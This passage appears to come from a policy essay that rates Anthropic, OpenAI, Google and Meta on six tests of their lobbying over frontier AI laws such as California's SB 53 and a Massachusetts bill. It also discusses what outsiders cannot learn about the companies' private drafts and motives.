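The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation offers a useful standard for all of these proposals. Its *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* says that a federal law should displace state laws on frontier AI only if it meets a set of minimum conditions, and that the government must always keep the power to act when private evaluators fail. Anthropic's October draft would have failed this test because it displaced state laws and gave the government little power of its own.

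### How the developers do on the six tests

The table applies the six tests for a developer's lobbying to what was public in early December 2026. "Unknown" means the public evidence is not enough to decide.

| Test | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rule binds the company that asks for it | Yes | Yes, for the yearly audits it prefers | Unknown | Unknown |
| Someone else enforces the rule | Yes in June; weakly in the October draft | Partly: audits against its own guidelines | Unknown | Unknown |
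| The company asks in public | Mixed: public framework, private draft | Public blueprint; private requests unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| The rule leaves room for stricter rules | No in October; yes since November | No in Massachusetts, where it wants the Illinois model | Unknown | Unknown |
| The company shares what it knows | Partly; what it holds back is unknown | Partly; what it holds back is unknown | Partly; what it holds back is unknown | Partly; what it holds back is unknown |
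| The company does not fund efforts against the same aim | No known conflict | Its president backed Leading the Future; the company's own funding is unknown | Unknown | Funds groups that fight state AI rules |

Every developer gets the same rating for sharing what it knows, because state law now requires all of them to disclose something and outsiders can't check what they leave out. A rating of "unknown" for Google or Meta does not count as a pass, because both companies have been clearer about what they oppose than about what they would support.

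Anthropic has the best record of the four. It backed SB 53 before any other large developer, asked for mandatory testing in June and supported outside reviews in Massachusetts when OpenAI and Google did not. But its private draft, the most embarrassing of the documents, only weakly passed the test about enforcement and failed the one about stricter rules. Anthropic publicly corrected that failure within six weeks, under pressure from critics.

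### What outsiders cannot find out

Anthropic may have received bad marks partly because someone gave its draft bill to Politico. OpenAI, Google and Meta may have sent Congress drafts that nobody leaked, and those could be better or worse than Anthropic's. Amodei says that most of his work on legislation happens in private, and that for each article he published in a major newspaper, he made many similar efforts that took as much of his time. Lobbying disclosures do not help with the comparison, because they leave out what a company asked for.

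Motives are no easier to establish. A company could have written the October draft because it sincerely feared political abuse of the power to block models, or because it wanted to protect its revenue. Amodei admits that Anthropic is not free of bias, but he asks critics not to attribute every disagreement to its commercial interests, since its staff have experience of training and releasing models that most advocates lack. That request is reasonable, and OpenAI could make the same one about Massachusetts, where it may sincerely believe that reviews every four months would slow down useful defensive tools.

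Nobody can know what would have happened without the lobbying. Amodei is fairly sure that the original SB 1047 could never have become law, but its supporters may believe that a united safety movement with one company's enthusiastic support could have persuaded Newsom to sign it. SB 53 might have passed in a stronger form if fewer companies had fought it, or failed if Wiener had refused to compromise. The vote in Massachusetts will not settle the question either. If the AI section survives, Anthropic's support may have saved it, or the negotiators may have wanted it all along.
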